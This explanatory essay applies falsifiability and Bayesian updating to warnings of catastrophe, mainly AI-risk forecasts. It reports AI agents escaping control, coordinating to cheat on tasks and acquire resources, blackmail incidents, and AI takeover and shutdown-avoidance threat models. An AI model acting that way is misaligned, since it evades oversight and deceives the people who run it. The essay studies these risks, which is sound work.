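# Why people who warn of catastrophe avoid saying what would prove them wrong

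## What would count as evidence against a warning of catastrophe?

A warning of catastrophe is a public claim that a very large harm is likely enough to justify acting before it happens. Scientists, officials and campaigners have given such warnings about swine flu in 1976, nuclear winter, recombinant DNA, the cattle disease BSE, global warming and artificial intelligence. The people and organizations that give them ("warners") usually explain at length why they are worried, but they seldom name in advance an observation that would meaningfully lower their estimate of the risk. Such an observation, named in advance, is a disconfirmation criterion. When a warner offers none, critics tend to call the warning unfalsifiable, as some have done with warnings about AI.

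Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on the motives of the people giving the warning. But some of what looks like evasion comes from the form of the claim, and would be there even if they were all completely honest.

### "Some day" and "by 2030"

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, started from an asymmetry between proof and disproof. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that general laws are in effect prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine", so a single working machine would disprove it. For claims that something exists, the asymmetry is reversed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns. Finding one would prove that they exist, but failing to find one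 in this forest doesn't rule out finding one in another.

"It will happen some day" is like the claim that unicorns exist somewhere, which no number of searched forests can disprove. One catastrophe would confirm the prediction, but even a quiet century would not contradict it, because the catastrophe could still come later. "It will happen by 2030" would be proved wrong if 2030 ended without the event, and anyone could check on the first of January 2031.

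The sceptic who answers "it will never happen" has the opposite problem, since one event could refute that claim at any moment and no period of calm could prove it. When the warning has no date, only the catastrophe itself could settle the argument, and it would prove the warner right. The sceptic therefore cannot win, even if both sides argue in good faith.

Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", not just that a claim be refutable in principle. He complained that Marxists had begun with testable predictions and then revised the theory to save it each time one failed. He also accepted that in practice a single contrary observation is rarely enough to refute a theory, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault.

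### Why nobody can refute "10%"

Serious warners usually give a catastrophe a probability, such as 10% by a given year, rather than say flatly that it will happen. No single outcome refutes that forecast, since it gave a 90% chance that nothing would happen and still allowed for the catastrophe. Popper ran into the same difficulty with coins. A fair coin can produce any run of heads, however long, so no run strictly contradicts the claim that it is fair. He proposed a convention of treating sufficiently improbable results as ruled out. That works for coins because we can toss them again, but we can't rerun a century to test a forecast about it.

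A comparison works better than a yes-or-no question. We can ask how probable the observation was if the warning is right, and how probable it was if the warning is wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 counts in favour of the warning, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, however dramatic it is.

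Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, it reads:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) also gives a version that is easier to use by hand. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Then:

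new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This is why waiting settles so little of the disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. If 2100 arrives without one, the concerned group will have given that outcome a probability of 75% and the sceptics 99.9%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.75. Someone who began by giving the two views equal weight would then give 43% to the concerned group's view and 57% to the sceptics'.

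### Ten quiet years

Suppose someone warns of a hazard that they think is 30% likely to be real. They also think that the hazard, if real, has a 5% chance of striking in any one year, and that otherwise it will never strike. Ten years pass and nothing happens.

If the hazard is real and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, the probability of ten quiet years is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If it is not real, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60, which lowers the odds that the hazard is real from 0.43 to 0.26. After a decade without a disaster, the warner's estimate of that probability should fall from 30% to about 20%, which is still two-thirds of what it was.

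Suppose the same warner also names a precursor, an observable event that should come before the catastrophe if the warning is right and is less likely if it is wrong. The precursor has an 80% chance of appearing within a stated period if the hazard is real, and a 10% chance if it is not. If the period ends without it, that outcome had a probability of 20% if the hazard is real and 90% if not. The ratio is 0.22, which lowers the probability that the hazard is real from 30% to about 9%. It would take about 29 quiet years to lower it that far.

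| What happens | Probability if the hazard is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 29% |
| Ten quiet years | 60% | 100% | 0.60 | 20% |
| The precursor fails to appear | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 9% |
| The precursor appears | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |

A precursor is a sort of diagnostic test, and it can be a poor one. If a real hazard produced the precursor only 30% of the time, not seeing it would lower the warner's estimate of the probability of catastrophe only to 25%. The precursor also needs its own deadline, because otherwise the warner can always say that it has yet to appear.

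The weakness is that someone has to supply the 80% and the 10%, and for a hazard with no history that person may be guessing. Lohn points out that people with very different states of knowledge can state the same probability. One person can reach 25% by being 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of none. Another can reach it by being 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of none and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%, because 0.1% is a quarter of 0.4%. Lohn would have policymakers ask not only for the probability but also how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. A warner who can answer the last question is close to having a disconfirmation criterion, while one who can't may not know enough about the hazard to have one.

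### Having it both ways

The last two rows of the table depend on each other. Before the period begins, the warner should expect the precursor with 31% probability (0.3 × 0.8 plus 0.7 × 0.1) and its absence with 69%. The average of the two possible results, 77% and 9%, weighted by those probabilities, is 30%, the warner's starting belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky names and derives the general principle in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Whatever the numbers, the belief one expects to hold after looking must equal the belief one holds now, so if some result would raise a belief, its absence must lower it.

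A rare and alarming event can greatly strengthen belief in a warning, while its absence weakens that belief only slightly. But its absence must weaken the belief at least a little. So anyone who would treat a certain event as proof that their warning was right has already accepted that its absence would count against the warning, perhaps only weakly, whether or not anybody has written this down.

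Yudkowsky's historical example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof that the accused was a witch, but so did a virtuous one, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. Fear in prison and calm in prison both counted as proof too. People at any one trial heard only one half of each pair, so it was hard to notice that the opposite evidence would have led to the same verdict. Yudkowsky thinks this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

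Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, did the same thing with a warning of catastrophe as the US government was deciding to intern Japanese Americans. In a statement of 21 February 1942, printed by the Digital History website as *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, he noted that the state had seen no sabotage and no "fifth column" activity, meaning secret work for the enemy. Others found this reassuring, but Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because it suggested to him that the blow had been timed for a later date.

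Warren's argument fails because calm was at least as likely if there was no network as if a disciplined network was waiting for its signal. The likelihood ratio therefore could not rise above 1, and the calm was not evidence that a network existed. The most that Warren could have concluded from it was that a network, if there was one, was more likely to be disciplined than careless. Sabotage would have alarmed Warren, and its absence alarmed him too. His warning was therefore unfalsifiable in the strict sense, because nothing that anyone could observe before the attack would have counted against it.

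### Changing one's mind, standing down and raising the alarm

"If we see X, then..." can introduce three different commitments. A disconfirmation criterion commits the warner to thinking the risk is smaller if X happens. The other two concern action rather than belief. A stand-down rule sets when precautions end, and a trigger sets when they begin. People who ask for one of these commitments often get another.

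A forecast of an earthquake at Parkfield, in a thinly populated part of California, illustrates all of them. It is a clear example partly because a moderate earthquake there would not be a catastrophe. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, one every 22 years on average. In 1985 scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) predicted that the next would come around 1988, and with 95% probability by the end of 1992.

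The forecast earthquake had not come by the end of 1992. That date was, in effect, a disconfirmation criterion for the model behind the forecast, which assumed that strain built up at a constant rate and that the same patch of fault broke in the same way each time. If earthquakes had instead come at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of eight years without one would have been about 70%. Under the model, it was 5%. Somebody who was 90% sure of the model in 1985 should have been a little under 40% sure by the end of 1992.

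The official review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), abandoned the model as too simple, partly because measurements had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes differed. Its working group added that the original calculation should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. A harsher critique, *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), argued that the 95% window, calculated with the proper statistics, had closed in October 1991, and that the forecast had left out the 1934 earthquake because it did not fit the pattern.

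The same working group still thought Parkfield the most likely place in the country for a moderate earthquake, and noted that current estimates clustered around 10% a year. This reasoning differs from Warren's, though it can sound similar. The missed date was evidence against the idea that the fault breaks on a regular schedule, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it would break again, since it had broken six times since 1857 and was still under load. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck in 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, refuse to count it as a late success, because it also differed in character from the predicted one and was to be expected anyway under a simple null hypothesis. They add that later versions of the model have more adjustable parameters and are "harder to falsify", the same problem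 Popper saw in patching a theory.

The Parkfield experiment also had alert levels, from D up to A. Small signals triggered level D about 100 times from mid-1985 onwards, and a magnitude 4.5 earthquake triggered level A once, in October 1992. Level A meant a 37% probability of the forecast earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake did not happen in that time, but this was only mild evidence against the people who had set the level, because they had given that outcome a 63% probability.

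The working group became less confident in the model but continued monitoring because the instruments were already in place and cheap to run, and a probability of 10% a year was high enough to justify the effort. Precautions can also be worth keeping at a low probability if the potential loss is large enough. Conversely, a precaution may be dropped because it becomes too expensive, even if the estimated risk hasn't changed. Someone who declines to say when precautions should end therefore hasn't necessarily refused to say what would change their mind about the risk.

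### When people listen

The Parkfield earthquake forecast was easier to test than most warnings of catastrophe because nothing people did in response could prevent the earthquake. When no earthquake came in the predicted period, that was clear evidence against the forecast.

Suppose instead that the authorities believe the warner with the 30% estimate, and that their precautions cut the yearly risk from a real hazard from 5% to 0.5%. Ten quiet years now have a probability of 95% if the hazard is real and 100% if it is not, so the estimate falls only from 30% to 29%. If the precautions work completely, quiet years are equally likely whether or not the hazard is real, so they are no evidence about whether the warning was right.

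When little harm occurs after precautions are taken, people tend to conclude that there was little danger and that the precautions were a waste. This misreading is called the preparedness paradox: the better a society responds to a warning, the more foolish the warning looks afterwards. Those who gave the warning can make the opposite mistake and credit the precautions for every year in which nothing happens, even though nothing would have happened if the hazard had never existed either. A quiet period after precautions should leave both sides with roughly the beliefs they held before the precautions began.

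Evidence can still come from places the precautions don't reach, such as a country that ignored the warning. If the precautions don't affect a precursor, its absence still lowers the probability of a real hazard from 30% to 9%. If they suppress the precursor so that a real hazard would produce it only 20% of the time, its absence lowers the probability only to about 28%. A warner who names a precursor must therefore also say whether it should still appear once people have acted on the warning.

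## Do those who warn about AI say what would change their minds, and could they?

Eliezer Yudkowsky derived the rule that if seeing a sign would support a belief, not seeing it must count against that belief. He is also the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's training methods give an AI preferences that nobody chose or can foresee, and that an AI much more capable than people would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

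Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book gives no way to find out whether this is true. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their critics tell them this work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). They ask only what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that come first, and if it predicts nothing about them, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

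Critics also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and that when the evidence seemed to go against the two men, they said their theory had always allowed for it. Popper made much the same complaint about the Marxists.

Matthew Barnett had made a similar argument in 2024, in reply to MIRI's announcement of its communications strategy. On Barnett's reading, several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while Barnett put it below 20%. Barnett argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be that confident about the outcome should be able to predict something surprising about the years before it.

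Another critic in the same exchange applied Yudkowsky's own rule to MIRI, which seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, they must have been more likely under MIRI's theory than under the alternatives, and the opposite observations would have had to lower its confidence. So the theory must already have been making testable predictions. The one exception to this argument is that people can also become more confident by thinking of a better argument, without seeing anything new.

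People who warn about AI do sometimes make claims that could be proved wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That prediction would be wrong if such an AI existed and people carried on as before. MIRI would also be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. Neither test helps anyone decide what to do this year, because the first requires building the AI that MIRI expects to kill everyone, and the second takes until the 2040s.

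### Predicting the end but not the way there

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Their book includes a story about how an AI might wipe out humanity. In its online notes, *One Extinction Scenario*, they explain that the story is not a prediction. Each step may be plausible, but the whole sequence quickly becomes very unlikely as steps are added. Ten steps that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all happening. The ending can still be likely if most of the other paths lead there too.

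Chess is the usual illustration. A human can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player, but can be quite sure of losing to it. That confidence rests on a long record of games under fixed rules. When people apply the comparison to AI, they assume most of the conclusion. Barnett listed the assumptions: that the AI is one player and humanity the other, that the AI wants to win at all, and that winning means killing everyone and not just ending up with more resources.

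A game of chess does have warning signs. A beginner may think the position is level until shortly before checkmate, but a strong player or a second program can detect the advantage building. The example therefore supports only the weaker claim that most people would miss the signs beforehand, not that there would be none.

In 2024, one of MIRI's defenders used the analogy that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another participant replied that anyone with a climate forecast for 2100 almost always has one for 2040 and 2070 too, and would look suspicious without them. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where in the sky it will be before it arrives. It's reasonable to ask people who warn of a catastrophe what their theory predicts for the years before it, though it would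 be unfair to demand predictions of arbitrary facts, such as which company will be ahead.

Radioactive decay shows that a later state can be easier to predict than an earlier one. An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying within a minute, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour, because decay happens once and doesn't reverse. Human extinction would also happen once and be irreversible. But the prediction about the atom can be tested before the hour is up. If the atom hasn't decayed after ten minutes, an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has occurred, and the stated half-life is probably wrong. This test is possible because someone stated a half-life. A similar test for AI would need a stated yearly risk, or a stated level of ability at which the danger should begin to show.

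Another defender pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci could guess from birds that people would fly some day, centuries before anyone knew how. Barnett would accept that sort of argument for the claim that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but not for a probability above 80%. That seems right, because Leonardo could learn from birds that flight was possible, but not how likely the first aeroplane was to crash.

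One person who shared some of MIRI's worries predicted that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs would probably arrive before any deadly one, but doubted that this would persuade anyone if it came true. It shouldn't, because people who expect no catastrophe predict the same thing.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no agreed sign that artificial general intelligence is near. He starts with a 1960s experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that people can often see the smoke for themselves, and that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it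 lets everyone know that everyone else knows too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky did not expect anything to serve that purpose for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Even inventors often fail to foresee their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903. The essay also describes a conference at which Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. Barnett later made much the same demand of MIRI, and the experts evidently found it hard to meet as well.

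This is persuasive as an argument about action, since people who wait for a trigger that everybody accepts may wait until it's too late. It is weaker as an argument about belief, because evidence may persuade a careful observer long before anything persuades the crowd. And by Yudkowsky's own rule, anyone who holds that the absence of signs is no evidence at all has to accept that the appearance of signs would be no evidence either.

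In November 2026 METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The estimate acted rather like a fire alarm, prompting many people to reconsider when superintelligence might arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing, and asks why they needed to hear it from three people at METR.

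This fits the smoke experiment well, since much of the news was already out and people responded when a respected group confirmed it. It fits the essay's title less well, because one report led many people to change their forecasts at about the same time. Still, the report was only a partial alarm, and many sceptics did not change their minds.

### Evidence that comes too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has a simpler defence. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but doesn't claim that the number is precise. The number reflects several of the most basic arguments about AI, which remain unsettled and which Irving doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. In Lohn's terms, a good part of that 50% is ignorance.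 This defence isn't an evasion, and it amounts to a prediction that the evidence will not bring informed people into agreement before the point of no return.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more specific reason for expecting this. In a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second. Engineers can learn little about a strong AI from a weak one that behaves well. The weak one never had the opportunity to take over, so a direct test would require building the strong one.

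Some people who warn about AI argue that companies train chatbots to talk in a friendly way, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its motives were. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies would look the same whether they were a kindness or part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes the plot seriously without specific evidence for it.

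When an observation is equally likely whether a belief is true or false, people keep the belief they started with. We start out trusting co-workers because almost none of the many we have known were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AIs, so the two sides rely on different analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from evolution, which gave humans a love of ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues think training an AI is more like bringing up a child, who reliably absorbs many of the surrounding culture's values. Seeing a friendly chatbot does little to change either side's belief.

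There is also evidence beyond friendly talk. People give AI systems new tools and use them in situations their training never covered, and Barnett and colleagues note that we rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system too weak to succeed has no reason to try. That would be fair if they also said how capable a system would have to be before they would expect to catch one trying. They also list six incidents of bad behaviour, including blackmail, that they say their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues dispute what the incidents show, but anyone who treats them as support for the theory should have been ready to treat their absence as evidence against it.

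Some people who worry about AI already give some weight to good behaviour by current models. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose the considered values of one model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human, but remains very worried about future systems. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is real but is only weak evidence about the models that matter most.

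Whether people who warn about AI could name evidence that would change their minds depends partly on whether there is a sharp line between AIs that are too weak to resist control and AIs that can take over. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is. They point out that Microsoft is neither helpless nor able to conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend some time in that middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. People could watch for problems during that period and fix them. If they are right, dangerous AI would have precursors, and those who warn about it should be able to name some.

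### Twenty-two people look for a test

The figures of 25% and 0.1% that Lohn cites come from an attempt to do that. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI experts, and the 11 sceptics were two more experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They had eight weeks to look for "cruxes", questions, usually answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

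*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, reports a debate between people concerned about AI risk and sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change owed little to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that the risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

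The researchers' best question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself without human help, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calculates that the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

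The people giving the warning accepted the question as a test that could count against their view. If the answer turned out to be no, they would worry less, because AI would have advanced for years without these abilities showing up. The sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, would worry more if somebody demonstrated the abilities.

A good crux can also matter much more to one person than to the argument between two. For at least half the participants in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle who could tell them whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The researchers give an example of what this means. A concerned person who starts at 25% might think that a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted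 by their probabilities, is the starting belief:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

These figures imply that the event is about five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. That makes it about as strong a piece of evidence as the missing precursor in the earlier example. So a warner could name an observation that would cut their estimate by three-quarters and still think it 80% likely that it would never come. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, the equivalent is an alarming event, also with a 20% chance, that would raise the estimate to 3.37%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would fall to 0.41%.

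The best shared question closes only 5% of the gap, partly because of arithmetic. A warner and a sceptic can expect an event to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is, as long as the warner remains the more worried of the two. Suppose the warner puts the risk at 25%, the sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give some event a 20% chance. If it happens, they move to 45% and 4%, and the gap between them grows from 24 points to 41. If it doesn't, they move to 20% and 0.25%, and the gap shrinks to 19.75 points. The average of the two gaps, weighted by how likely each is, is still 24 points. An earlier tournament run by the same institute found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the short term, even though they disagreed about extinction.

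Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Observations made by 2030 are unlikely to close a gap of about 400 years.

This gives Irving's pessimism some support. Well-informed people looked hard for early evidence that would settle the matter and didn't find it. The study was small, though, and the researchers considered the questions one at a time. They didn't know how the answers were correlated, so they couldn't say how far several of them together would move people. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some participants may be waiting for each other, like the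 students in the smoke.

Events in 2026 have made a reassuring answer to the dangerous-capability question less likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. Over the summer, groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is fairly direct evidence of one of the three abilities. The evidence that agents can avoid shutdown is less clear, since in the same account several of these groups ended and new ones started. The question could be answered yes at any time before 2030, once somebody judges that the evidence covers all three abilities, but it can't be answered no until the deadline.

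### Tests of speed

Since 2025, several people who warn about AI have published forecasts that could turn out wrong. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the route to superintelligence. They made it as concrete and quantitative as they could because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The group has since moved its forecast dates both earlier and later.

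Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, did something similar on a smaller scale. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that very fast progress might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by that August, which it did not achieve. The length of task that AI could manage had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but without any very large jump.

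The forecasts of November 2026 are bolder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also say that METR's findings surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates implied at under 4%. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an automated researcher existed by the end of 2028.

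These are real tests, but they mostly test how fast AI is becoming more capable. If 2028 ends without an automated researcher, the forecasters will have been wrong about the pace, but what such an AI would do to people will be as uncertain as before. Similarly, the missed date at Parkfield was strong evidence against a regular schedule of earthquakes but only weak evidence against another earthquake. Slower progress would still lower the risk for the next few years, and perhaps the total risk as well, if people used the extra time to prepare.

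FRI's dangerous-capability question is more useful in this respect because it is about abilities an AI would need to escape human control. A question about what AIs choose to do with such abilities would be better still. The concerned participants' favourite cruxes tended to be about alignment, which suggests that they knew what they were uncertain about.

### What a quiet year would tell us

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responded to the new forecasts with a warning about harm itself. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the post. Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as major wars or the release of bioweapons. (Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They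 Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, attributes the same sentence to Paul Christiano, apparently by mistake, five days after Wennerberg had quoted it as Shlegeris's.)

Shlegeris's warning has a probability and a deadline, but a year without the catastrophe would hardly count against it. Shlegeris gave an 80% chance that life would be normal in November 2027, and a rival who put the risk at 1% would have given that outcome 99%. If life is normal when the date comes, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8, so someone who began by giving the two views equal weight would then give Shlegeris's 45%. If the catastrophe did happen, the ratio would be 20 in Shlegeris's favour.

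Other recent warnings have the same property. Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a 1 in 3 chance that on the current trajectory there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (interview with Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In January 2026, Greg Colbourn, who wants a treaty banning superintelligent AI, warned of a 10% chance of AGI that year (*AI Risk timelines*, 2026). The table compares each of these forecasts with a rival forecast of 1%.

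| Forecast | Warner's probability | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't happen | Equal weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year (Christiano) | 10% | 0.91 | 48% |
| AGI during 2026 (Colbourn) | 10% | 0.91 | 48% |
| Death, enslavement or severe disruption within a year (Shlegeris) | 20% | 0.81 | 45% |
| Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Christiano) | 33% | 0.67 | 40% |
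| AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | 35 to 65% | 0.66 to 0.35 | 40 to 26% |

The strongest tests in the table are about what AI will be able to do, and the forecasts of actual harm are among the weakest. This is almost unavoidable, because an AI can't take over until it is capable of doing so. The capability is therefore at least as likely as the takeover, and its absence is stronger evidence against the warnings than the absence of a takeover. Some of the forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI development. If governments or companies did, a year without the predicted harm would be even weaker evidence against those forecasts.

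Repeating the forecast makes it easier to test. Someone who warned of a 20% risk every year for ten years would have given ten quiet years a probability of about 11%, while the rival at 1% a year would have given them about 90%. The likelihood ratio would be 0.12, which is stronger evidence than the missing precursor in the earlier example. A reader who began by giving the two forecasts equal weight would now give the warner's 11%. But this only works if the warner publishes a new number each year and somebody keeps a record of them. Shlegeris could also make a single year a much better test by saying what should happen during it if the 20% is about right, even if the worst does not happen.

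## What does a warner risk by naming a test that may fail?

Suppose Shlegeris did say what should happen by November 2027, and it didn't happen. Readers would know the prediction was wrong, and some would conclude that the whole warning was wrong too. A warner who predicts only the catastrophe itself avoids this embarrassment, because there is never a day when people can say the warning has failed.

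The risk is larger than it looks, because an honest test of an honest warning will often fail. The warner in the earlier example was 30% sure that a hazard was real, and naming the precursor in public meant a 69% chance of a visible failure. That would look like a failed prediction even though the warner had made no mistake, since anyone who puts a risk at 30% already thinks there is probably no hazard.

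### Why experts avoid saying "I don't know"

Many warners, asked what would change their minds, could only honestly answer that they don't know. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain why experts dislike giving that answer. In the model, a decision maker asks an expert whether, for example, a chemical is harmful. The expert cares mainly about looking competent. Not all experts are competent, and not all questions can be answered from the research. Only a competent expert with an answerable question learns the truth. A competent expert who finds no answer can conclude that nobody knows, but an incompetent one can't tell whether the question is answerable.

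Suppose experts are asked whether a chemical is harmful, and it is as likely to be harmful as not. Half of all experts are competent, and half of all questions are answerable. If everyone is honest, a quarter of the experts give an answer, all of them competent. The other three-quarters say "I don't know", and only a third of them are competent. Admitting ignorance therefore lowers the audience's estimate of the chance that an expert is competent from 50% to 33%. A confident answer raises it to 100%, which gives experts who don't know the answer a reason to bluff.

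In the model, waiting to see who was right doesn't stop ignorant experts from guessing. A guess has an even chance of being right and making the expert look competent. A wrong guess reveals the expert's ignorance, but so does saying "I don't know", so the audience's estimate of the expert's competence is 33% in both cases. On average, an expert who guesses ends up at 67%.

It works better to check whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who says that nobody knows will be proved right, and one who guessed would look like a fraud. Incompetent experts may still bluff, because with these numbers they average 50% by guessing and 25% by admitting ignorance. The check therefore makes only some of the ignorant experts honest. Backus and Little suggest consulting several experts, or having someone trained in research methods judge which claims are credible.

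This partly protects a warner like Irving, who says that decisive evidence about AI won't arrive in time. That is a claim about the question, and other experts can examine it. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study came close to this when they found no early test that would settle the argument. A warner who has no good test can cite that result, but only after admitting to having none. It doesn't help someone who sounds certain and changes the subject.

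### Reporting what is likely instead of what one saw

Debrah Meloso, Salvatore Nunnari and Marco Ottaviani studied a related temptation in a laboratory experiment, which Newswise summarizes. They used two urns of balls, each ball with a blue or orange core inside a blue or orange shell. In one urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell's colour had nothing to do with the core's. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and the players didn't know which. A "forecaster" saw the shell and reported its colour. An "evaluator" then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the urn with matching shells. The forecaster earned more when that estimate was higher.

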